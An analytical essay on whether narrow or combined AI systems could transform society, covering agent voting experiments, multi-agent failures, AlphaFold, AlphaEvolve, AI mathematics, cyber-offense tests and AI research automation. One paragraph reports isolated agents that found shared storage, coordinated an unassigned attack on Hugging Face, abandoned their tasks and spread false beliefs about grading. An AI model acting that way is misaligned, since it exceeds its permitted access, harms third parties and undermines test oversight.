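The industrial revolution is the best historical example of machines without general ability transforming society. Each of its machines, such as the steam engine or the spinning machine, could do only a narrow range of tasks. The case refutes the idea that a transformation requires machines that match people at every kind of task. It gives less support to the idea that a single specialised system could be enough, because a cluster of technologies was responsible.

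Even the industrial revolution may not have been a discontinuity. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that world output over the last 10,000 years fits a hyperbola. On that curve, growth was always going to speed up at some point, and industrialisation looks more like a continuation than a break. Whether it counts as a discontinuity depends on the choice of curve, as it does for the *Great Eastern*.

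Martin and Eth use the agricultural and industrial revolutions to estimate how fast the economy might grow after human-level AI if there were no intelligence explosion. Extrapolating from how much each revolution sped up growth suggests that output would then double every few days or weeks. They adjust this estimate for how hard further improvements in AI turn out to be, and allow for an error of several factors of ten. Such a wide margin is justified because two transitions can't establish a pattern, and neither involved machines that could help design their successors.

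People also did the work that the machines of the industrial revolution couldn't. They fed and repaired the machines, decided what to make and carried the goods to market. People can do the same for sub-human AI for as long as they can keep up with it. The history of steam and cotton gives no evidence about what happens after that.

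## Experiments on combining AI systems

Limited AI systems might make up for each other's weaknesses, as people made up for the weaknesses of early machines. Researchers can test this directly instead of looking for historical parallels.

The simplest way to combine AI systems is to have copies of one system catch each other's mistakes. Suppose an AI agent gets 1% of steps wrong, and a task has 1,000 steps, all of which must be right. The agent completes the task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Now suppose three agents attempt each step independently and the majority answer counts. The majority can be wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong, which has a probability of

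3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is an error rate of 0.03% per step, and it raises the chance of completing the task to about 74%. More attempts make much longer tasks possible:

| Attempts at each step | Error per step | Success at 1,000 steps | Success at a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 3 | 0.03% | 74% | Practically zero |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99% | 0.005% |
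| 7 | 0.00003% | Almost 100% | 71% |
| 9 | 0.000001% | Almost 100% | 99% |

Each extra pair of attempts cuts the error rate by a factor of roughly 30, so nine mediocre agents per step can complete a task that no single agent could.

This works only if the errors are independent. If the 1% consists of ten steps that the model always gets wrong, all nine agents will agree on the wrong answers there, and the task will fail every time. An agent also has to be able to do each step without having done the previous ones, and there has to be a way to tell whether two answers are the same. Moves in a board game meet both requirements, but paragraphs of a novel meet neither, because each depends on the whole book and no two agents would write the same one.

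### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tried this on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

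Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate agent. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering. An agent received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and it returned the next move and the new position. The system kept asking fresh agents about the same move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If an agent is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong answer, a required lead of *k* votes picks the right answer with probability

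pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a lead of two votes would give about a 35% chance of completing all the moves, and a lead of three would give 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long takes only slightly more than ten times as much computation. The system solved the puzzle without error.

Voting after every move is essential. If agents with a 1% error rate per move each made 1,000 moves before voting, only about one in 23,000 would reach the right answer. Correct answers would still match, but getting two of them would take tens of thousands of attempts.

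The errors seem to have been mostly independent. In two runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. But in the full run, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than independence would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this problem by throwing away long or badly formatted answers. Long answers usually meant the model had become confused, and those longer than about 700 tokens (word fragments) were wrong about 10% of the time.

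The task was unusually favourable. The instructions included a strategy that works for any even number of disks, so no agent had to work out how to solve the puzzle. The moves were all about equally difficult, the state of the puzzle fitted into a short description, and a program could check whether two answers matched exactly. A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test whether language models can carry out a long plan rather than think of one. They mention promising early results with agents that also vote on how to divide up a problem, but only for multiplying large numbers.

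The experiment therefore removes one objection to combined systems, that small errors must accumulate until any long task fails. Weak models may be enough for work that somebody has already reduced to simple steps. But most of the difficulty in research or management is in deciding what the steps should be.

### Why teams of agents fail

Most multi-agent systems divide work by role instead of into tiny steps. One agent might plan a program, another write it and a third test it. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) examined such systems. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, the study covered seven popular software frameworks for organising agents and more than 200 tasks, and found that teams of agents often did little better than a single agent.

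To find out why, Cemri and colleagues examined records of the agents' work, more than 1,600 of them according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. *Beyond the Leaderboard* attributes about 42% of failures to the way people had set up the system, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. Another 37% came from agents misunderstanding each other or failing to pass on information. The remaining fifth or so involved poor checking or stopping too early.

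Imas and colleagues add that these systems failed at between 41% and 87% of tasks, depending on the workflow. These rates don't show whether a team is worse than a single agent, which may fail at the same tasks. The direct comparison with single agents is more informative, and a later study supports it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent with the same tools and information often matched or beat a team at much lower cost. This fits the earlier suspicion that the four agents in the financial-report example succeeded mainly because each had a tool that the others lacked.

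Teams can also do much worse than one agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), as cited by Imas and colleagues, found that adding agents lowered performance by 39–70% on sequential planning, where each step depends on the ones before, and that groups without coordination amplified early errors by up to 17.2 times. In the Towers of Hanoi, extra agents cancelled errors because they all answered the same small question and the system compared their answers. If each agent instead builds on the last one's work and nothing checks it, a mistake can spread through everything that follows. The planning result is weak evidence about tasks with parts that agents can do in parallel, such as searching many documents.

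If bad organisation causes many of the failures, a better way of organising agents could produce a sudden improvement without better models, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest. Such an improvement is still possible, but Cemri and colleagues found that changing the instructions or the rules for communication wasn't enough, and that teams needed deeper changes, such as agents that are better at understanding each other.

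### How many agents a team is really worth

Thirty agents that always give the same answer provide no more information than one. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure this with a team's effective size, the number of independent agents that would provide as much information. If *N* agents have an average correlation of ρ between their answers, the effective size is

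N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between agents is 0.5, ten agents are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and thirty are equivalent to 1.9. A team of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent agents, where ρ is the correlation, so the limit here is 2. The limit disappears only if the correlation falls towards zero as the team grows.

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams of up to 30 agents, mostly copies of one small open model, on difficult multiple-choice questions and on mathematical word problems. Every agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice. Before revising, agents saw each other's answers in the debate condition, only their own in the self-correction condition, and answers to unrelated questions in the placebo condition.

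On the word problems, teams of the smallest model improved from about 10% accuracy to 26–28%. But self-correction raised accuracy more than debate did (18.2 percentage points versus 16.4), so agents apparently benefited from a second attempt and not from each other's ideas. The placebo produced about as much variety in answers as self-correction did. Debate also used 10 to 45 times as many input tokens per effective agent.

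The debating agents did learn something, since they changed more wrong answers to right ones than the reverse. But they also came to agree with each other, including on mistakes, which left less for a vote to correct. These are the limits on effective team size that Bertalanič and Fortuna estimate for debate:

| Test | Copies of a small model | Copies of a model about four times larger | Mix of three small models |
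|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard (university-level multiple choice) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| GSM-Hard (mathematical word problems) | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Copies of a larger model add less partly for a harmless reason: agents that are usually right will usually agree. But agreement can also hide shared errors. One small model that reasons before answering got 87% of the MMLU-Hard questions right on its own, and five copies agreed almost completely after a debate. Voting barely improved accuracy on this test, so the copies must often have agreed on the wrong answer.

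This explains much of the difference from the Towers of Hanoi. There, the model had the right method but made occasional mistakes, which another copy rarely repeated. On a hard science question, a model may not have learned the answer, or may have learned something false, and its copies have the same problem. Adding copies therefore does much more to make a system reliable than to give it new abilities.

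Bertalanič and Fortuna predicted the effective size of a 30-agent team from teams of five or fewer, with an average error of at most 12%. In teams of up to 30, size alone caused no sudden jump. All their agents answered the same question, though, so the tests don't show what happens when a larger team can divide a project into parts.

### Combining different models

The mixed teams in the table combine general models from three companies. Their members disagree more than copies of one model do, which raises the ceiling on every test. The theory of complementary teams predicts this effect, but it is quite small. Even a mixed team of 30 is worth fewer than three independent agents.

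A team with a larger effective size isn't always more accurate. Adding a much worse model would make the team's answers more varied, but could also make its vote wrong more often. Different models help most when each is good at something the others are bad at and the system has a way to pick which one to rely on.

The patchwork hypothesis needs a harder test, in which models that specialise in different fields work on a project that requires all of them. Bertalanič and Fortuna used general models, and every agent in the Towers of Hanoi experiment was a copy of the same model. Neither experiment can show whether a chemistry model, a programming model and a planning model could together do what no general model can. Meyerson and colleagues expect more ambitious systems to need different models for different roles, partly because the models' errors would then be more independent.

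A better coordinator may matter more than variety. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) compares a team of agents built on a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) with a single agent built on a model four times that size. On GAIA, a test of questions that require tools such as web search, the team matched the larger agent only when its orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work, reasoned before acting. This reasoning raised scores by 18.2 points on GAIA and 36.7 on AIME, a mathematics competition. Letting the other agents reason as well added very little.

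The result supports the idea that limited systems can make up for their small size by working together, although the team scored only 23 on GAIA. It also shows that gains are hard to attribute to teamwork, since most of the improvement came from letting one agent think for longer. Without that extra thinking, moving from one agent to a team gave mixed results.

### More agents or longer reasoning

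A company with more computing power can run more agents or let one agent reason for longer. The philosopher Toby Ord compared these options in *Swarm scaling* (2026). Imas and colleagues report that, by his estimates, a team's output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, and that adding agents brings roughly half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer.

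| Agents | Output if the power is 0.48 | Output if the power is 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 22.9 |

Imas and colleagues point out that the estimate leaves out speed, which is one of the main reasons to use a team of agents. A hundred agents cost a hundred times as much as one, but they can work at the same time, while a single agent has to reason step by step. A company that wants to finish its research before a competitor may accept a much higher cost for each result. If there are enough chips, the time saved could matter more for the speed of takeoff than the money wasted.

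Longer reasoning is also limited by a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, which is about a million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that reasons for longer than that has to summarise its earlier work and discard the original. In a comment on his analysis, Ord says that the usual measurements stop before this point, and he guesses that the gains from further reasoning are somewhat smaller beyond it. He says reasoning for many millions of tokens "could be pretty bad", which would make extra agents look better by comparison. Short benchmark questions never reach this limit, so they may underestimate the value of teams on very long projects.

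So far, single agents working for longer seem to have contributed more at the frontier than agents working together. Imas and colleagues cite a September 2026 interview in which the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. OpenAI has run thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems, but when it trains agents to work together, they easily settle into working separately. Brown's figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, though he has a better view of these systems than almost anyone outside the company.

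Agents can coordinate on a large scale without task-specific training to do so. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from each other found a shared storage area during a cybersecurity test. They used it as a message board, exchanging some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents thus pursued a common goal that nobody had given them, though Imas and colleagues treat the incident as a failure of coordination because the agents abandoned their assigned tasks and spread false beliefs about how the test would grade them. The incident had no control group, so it doesn't show how much the agents gained by working together.

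### When a test can replace a vote

Repeated attempts help agents most when something can reliably check the result. If an agent solves a problem 20% of the time and its wrong answers tend to be the same, a vote among its attempts will usually pick a wrong answer. But if a program can recognise a correct solution, one success is enough, and ten independent attempts will include at least one success 89% of the time. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by repeatedly changing and testing them, relies on this kind of checking.

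Software often comes close to meeting this condition, because agents can write tests and keep changing a program until it passes. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes one researcher's attempts to use this in software engineering (SWE). He used an orchestrator with Anthropic's models on two projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years. After he spent an hour or two writing guidance, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. The agents set poor priorities, wrote low-quality code and often stopped too early, so he had to remind them to continue. These mistakes rarely ruined a project, because the agents could keep testing and repairing their work.

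He estimates that the time horizon at a 50% success rate is around 20 times longer for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than for METR's usual tasks. On a difficult AI research task, the same approach produced only a few days to just over a week of progress. The agents were bad at finding good ideas and choosing which ones to pursue, so they spent most of their time on small adjustments.

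These were informal trials, and the researcher didn't compare the orchestrated agents with one agent working alone on the same budget. The trials are good evidence that current AI can do very large, well-defined software projects, but weaker evidence that combining agents makes this possible. The easily checked part of AI research includes building internal tools and making code run faster. Many other parts require expensive experiments or good judgement, which adding more agents doesn't provide.

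Voting helps when a task splits into simple, separate steps, and repeated attempts help when results can be tested easily and reliably. Extra agents may also help with large projects that have parallel parts, at least by speeding them up. They can make sequential planning worse, and adding copies of a model helps little with questions that depend on knowledge or judgement the model lacks.

### Whether stronger models help

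Cemri and colleagues argued in 2025 that better models alone wouldn't fix the failures they had found, because even capable individuals can fail in a badly designed organisation. Later tests only partly settle whether this is right. On short questions, stronger models gain less from being combined, because they agree with each other more often. So a team of copies may lose its advantage as the copies improve, much as Ngo expected integrated systems to overtake collections of services.

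On long projects, however, better instructions and orchestration may become more useful as models improve. The researcher at Redwood Research found that Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of a task, and he needed both to get around this. They were still useful with the next version. He thinks they matter most when a task would fill at least a third of a model's context window, and that they will matter more for the next generation of models, which can attempt larger projects. Newer models might also be better at writing instructions for other agents.

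He found that poor judgement was now the biggest obstacle to automating his own research projects, and that agents' judgement was improving substantially more slowly than their general abilities. He could often compensate by having agents do much more low-value work. That is affordable when an extra attempt costs a few dollars of computing, but not when each attempt is a large training run.

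## Cases of AI changing a single field

In a few fields, AI has become very good at an important task while remaining limited elsewhere. AlphaFold, AlphaEvolve and GNoME, all from Google DeepMind, each do one kind of work, so they come closest to the idea of a specialised system that changes the world. The strongest systems in mathematics and cybersecurity are general language models that happen to excel there, so they are evidence about general systems with uneven abilities rather than specialised ones.

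These cases are a biased sample, because people write about the fields that changed. If companies had applied AI to a hundred fields and transformed four, the case studies would cover only those four. Cases can therefore show that a kind of change is possible, but not how often to expect it. Most also lack a control group (AlphaFold is the main exception), so it is easy to credit AI with progress that people were about to make anyway.

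### Protein structure

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. The shape helps explain what the protein does and which drugs might bind to it. Working out a single structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Researchers have done this for about 130,000 proteins since the 1970s, while databases hold hundreds of millions of sequences. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of structures predicted by AlphaFold2.

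By AlphaFold's fifth anniversary, Fortune (2025) was describing it and its successors as almost as fundamental to biochemistry as microscopes and pipettes. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that researchers still publish new experimental protein structures at about the same rate as before, even though AlphaFold can predict structures at almost no cost. They aren't just clearing a backlog, because over 60% of the structures deposited near the end of the study came from data collected after AlphaFold's release.

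One reason is that predictions are imperfect substitutes for experiments. In a comparison of about 100 structures, AlphaFold misplaced roughly 10% of the amino acids it placed "very confidently". It also tends to predict a protein's default shape, whereas a drug researcher may need to know the shape when a particular molecule is attached. Another possible reason is that experimenters prefer to keep doing what they trained for.

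Researchers who determine protein structures experimentally do use AlphaFold. The most common experimental method is much easier if they can start from the known structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, researchers used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no similar known structure than for proteins with one. The gap has since shrunk to under ten points, because researchers can start from a predicted structure instead. This is what AI Impacts would expect of a sub-human system that people can combine with their own skills.

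Hill and Stein measured AlphaFold's effect on other research by comparing two groups of proteins. About 8% of the proteins in a curated database already had an experimental structure, so AlphaFold added little to what people knew about them. It supplied the first structure for the rest. Research on the second group rose by 16–25% relative to the first, rising to 35–40% by 2024. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release, which makes AlphaFold a likely cause.

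A relative rise doesn't necessarily mean more research in total. If researchers publish 100 papers a year on each group, then shift ten papers' worth of work from the first group to the second, the second will have 110 papers and the first 90. That is a relative rise of 22%, but the total is still 200. The finding is better evidence that AlphaFold changed what biologists study than that it made biology faster.

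Early drug research shows no similar shift. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether potential drugs bind to each protein, and found no significant increase by 2024 for proteins with newly predicted structures. The estimate is noisy, and drug companies keep many of their tests private. A plausible explanation is that before anyone looks for a drug, researchers must establish what the protein does and whether it matters in disease, which takes experiments in cells and animals. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) lists later obstacles, including toxicity, clinical trials and regulatory approval. If finding structures took 5% of a ten-year drug project, doing it instantly would save six months.

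*Quo Vadis?* also reports an estimate by John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold, that the system has made structural biology about 5–10% more efficient. The estimate is modest, even though Jumper has good reason to be proud of the system.

The Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found a more favourable result. Papers linked to AlphaFold2 were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, and work building on it was 23–34% more likely to be cited in a patent. But the patent figure is similar to those for other leading methods in the field. The lab's project page, *Impacts of AI in Science*, describes the study as commissioned and its results as associations. Highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, according to a study that Hill and Stein cite, so their work might have attracted more citations anyway.

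AlphaFold is at best narrowly transformative on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's three levels. The change looks irreversible, because outsiders had already reproduced and extended much of the AlphaFold team's work before DeepMind broke up the team (Scientific American, *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*). It is less clear that the change is extreme enough, because biologists still do as many structural experiments as before. AlphaFold also lacks a strong feedback loop, since knowing more protein shapes does little to help build better AI.

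### Algorithm design

AlphaEvolve could have such a loop, because some of the algorithms it improves are used to train AI. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to a way of computing on encrypted data, sets out the procedure:

1. A programmer writes instructions and supplies a starting program, along with an evaluator that scores programs automatically.
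2. A language model proposes changes to programs from the pool.
3. The evaluator runs and scores the new versions.
4. The best correct versions go back into the pool, which the system keeps varied so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

The language model is general, but the system works only on problems where a program can score the answer. It is therefore limited to one kind of task, but not to one subject. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI agents for science, lists uses from scheduling work in data centres to designing circuits, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) applies the system to finding new mathematical constructions.

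Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small program that runs constantly on AI chips, cutting the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. AlphaEvolve is powered by Gemini models, so Gemini helped speed up its own training.

AlphaEvolve's feedback loop was real but very weak. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows roughly threefold a year, and at that rate developers gain 1% about every three days. The kernel became 23% faster but training time fell by only 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up about 5% of training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that 5%. AlphaEvolve would have to find about 69 separate savings of 1% to halve training time. Its developers called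 the gains moderate and said that the feedback took months.

These figures are the company's own, from 2025. They leave out the engineers' time that AlphaEvolve saves, which could matter more than the savings in computing. But the system can't choose its own problems, and stating a problem well is hard. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts worked for many months to find the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. If the evaluator rewards the wrong thing, the search will find solutions that score well but don't solve the intended problem.

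The method spreads easily where good evaluators exist. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. So far AlphaEvolve seems to fall short even of the narrow level, since a company that saves 1% on training is still doing the same work. A way to score research directions as easily as programs would matter much more.

### A disputed case in materials science

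GNoME predicts whether a hypothetical crystal would be stable or would break down into other substances. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that it had used GNoME to find 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. The company described this as equivalent to nearly 800 years of knowledge. Taken at face value, that would be larger than most of the historical jumps AI Impacts identified.

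The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many of the listed compounds were minor variations on known ones, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. They also objected to calling a compound a material before anyone had shown that it had a function.

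DeepMind pointed out that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals GNoME predicted. This is good evidence that GNoME can recognise stable crystals, but poor evidence that it speeds up discovery, because those laboratories made the crystals without its help.

A related dispute concerns the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California that reportedly made 41 new materials in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues analyzed its data in 2024 and concluded that it had made no new materials. They argued that in many cases the robots had probably made a known compound whose atoms were arranged in a less orderly way than predicted.

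AlphaFold's predictions were easier to trust than GNoME's because biologists had tens of thousands of experimental structures to compare them with and ran a regular blind contest for prediction methods. Materials scientists had no comparable way to check whether a crystal on GNoME's list was worth making. GNoME greatly increased the number of candidates, but they already had more than they could test. On this evidence, GNoME doesn't reach any of the three levels.

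### Mathematics

Mathematics has also had false claims of AI breakthroughs. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had instead found existing solutions that the keeper of a popular list of the problems didn't know about.

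The claims of 2026 are much harder to dismiss. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is correct but find it very hard to learn from.

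People had also been getting close to a solution. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, said everyone agreed that this would be the next Millennium Problem to be solved. AI may therefore have sped up the solution by less than the problem's reputation suggests. The effort also involved a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars in computing.

A month later, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express reports in *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. Companies rarely disclose how many problems they tried. The model produced something worth publishing on about 9% of the problems if each group corresponds to one problem, or 18% if each manuscript does.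 Neither assumption is exactly right, and OpenAI chose both the problems and what to publish, but the model evidently failed at most of what it tried.

It is still uncertain how many of the results are correct. OpenAI published versions of many proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A successful check rules out gaps in the logic, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. OpenAI acknowledges that the unchecked proofs may contain errors. In October, mathematicians had not yet confirmed some of the most important claims, such as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately.

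Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results, while IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the group hasn't endorsed them. The second account seems more likely, because the group's job was to advise on how to release results. Engadget also quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who regards the single-prompt claim as unverified until other people can run the model. He is questioning how the model produced the proofs, not whether they are right. How it produced them matters for forecasting, because a single cheap agent is much easier to copy than a swarm that costs millions.

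The new bottleneck is human understanding. Mathematicians wanted to solve Navier–Stokes partly because new insight into the equations might improve models of turbulence and aircraft lift. A proof that nobody can learn from doesn't provide that insight. The bottleneck may not last, since people can rewrite proofs, and later AI models might use a result that nobody understands.

Effects outside mathematics may reach cryptography first. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged government agencies to move to stronger encryption, citing discoveries by AI companies and progress in quantum computing. The companies had privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, but it isn't clear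 what the weaknesses are or how serious they are. In a joint statement, US agencies said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The warning makes it plausible that effects will spread from mathematics to the rest of society, but it is only weak evidence that they have begun to.

If most of the October results hold up, mathematics is a stronger candidate than protein science for narrowly transformative change, because AI would be doing the field's central task, not just supplying an input to it. The middle level would require large effects on the rest of life, and there are none yet.

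### Cybersecurity

Hospitals, banks and power stations already run on software, so an AI with a strong ability in cybersecurity could affect them without being skilled in their fields. AI companies therefore treat this ability as a danger threshold, whatever else a model can do. In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The 2025 version of its safety framework reserved this level for models that could, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

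The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested something close to that. In April 2026, it had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a harder simulation with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The typical cost was $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which needed 43 hours, and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which needed 15.

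A single pass-or-fail test exaggerates the change, as the ten-skill job did earlier, so going from never passing to always passing looks like a discontinuity. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used a range of challenges and found a large but less dramatic improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 15% to 30% on medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top category.

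Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. Unlike most real organisations' networks, this one was also small and had no cloud services. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) noted the network may have been more secure than many real ones. The NCSC doesn't regard the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

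ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of the rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC found that the weaknesses attackers exploited weren't new and that the tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The prime minister said that AI appeared to have enabled an attack that disrupted Britain's welfare department that month, but investigators hadn't confirmed this, and regular benefit payments continued.

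Skilled labour used to limit how many organisations an attacker could target, and AI is loosening that limit. Defenders can use AI to find their own weaknesses too, but they still have to fix them. Many rely on old equipment that they can't easily update, while the NCSC now wants organisations to deal with weaknesses within hours. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations adapt slowly, which is usually a reason to doubt that AI will have a sudden impact. In this case, slow adaptation makes a sudden impact more likely, because it leaves attackers more weaknesses to exploit.

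Cybersecurity is therefore the most plausible of these fields for a change beyond the narrow level, although no attack so far has come close to causing one. It offers less support for the specialised route. AISI reported that the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments, built their own tools and combined what they learned from different systems. A system with these general research skills would probably be useful for much more than breaking into networks.

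## Measurements from AI companies and other firms

If AI with uneven abilities already speeds up research, the effect should appear first at the companies that build it, because they get the newest models early and know best how to use them. Several of these companies now publish figures on how much of their work AI does.

The figures measure different things. *Four views of AI automation* distinguishes between speed-ups of a single model's work, a researcher who uses the model, the whole company, and the economy. The company level is the most useful for forecasting takeoff because it includes everything that might hold research back. There were no public studies at that level when the post appeared.

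### How much of the work AI does

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates half of Google's new code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the lines entering the company's production code in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic counts only the lines it can trace to Claude, which misses some of Claude's work, and the remaining lines include files that no person wrote either. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable. Neither measures how much time AI saves, because an engineer may spend hours deciding what to build and checking the result.

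In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without people). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

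Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic derived these figures from Slack messages and other internal records, and used AI to rate AI's work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk in having AI rate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

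A rise from 1% to 26% in six months is fast, but part of it may come from where the boundary between levels lies, because a small improvement could move many tasks from AL3 to AL4 at about the same time. The direct effect on speed could also be modest. If AI saved all the human time on the 26% of work it leads and none on the rest, research would be 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from work that people and Claude do together.

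OpenAI's main claim, in *Research acceleration* (2026), is that it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. The system is evidently useful, but OpenAI could not replace its research staff with it.

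### How much faster one company moves

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the investigation mentioned earlier, goes further by trying to measure the pace of the whole company. METR spent about 11 weeks interviewing staff and examining data on training, computing power and unreleased models.

The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR judges overall that the pace roughly doubled for well-specified tasks, but thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

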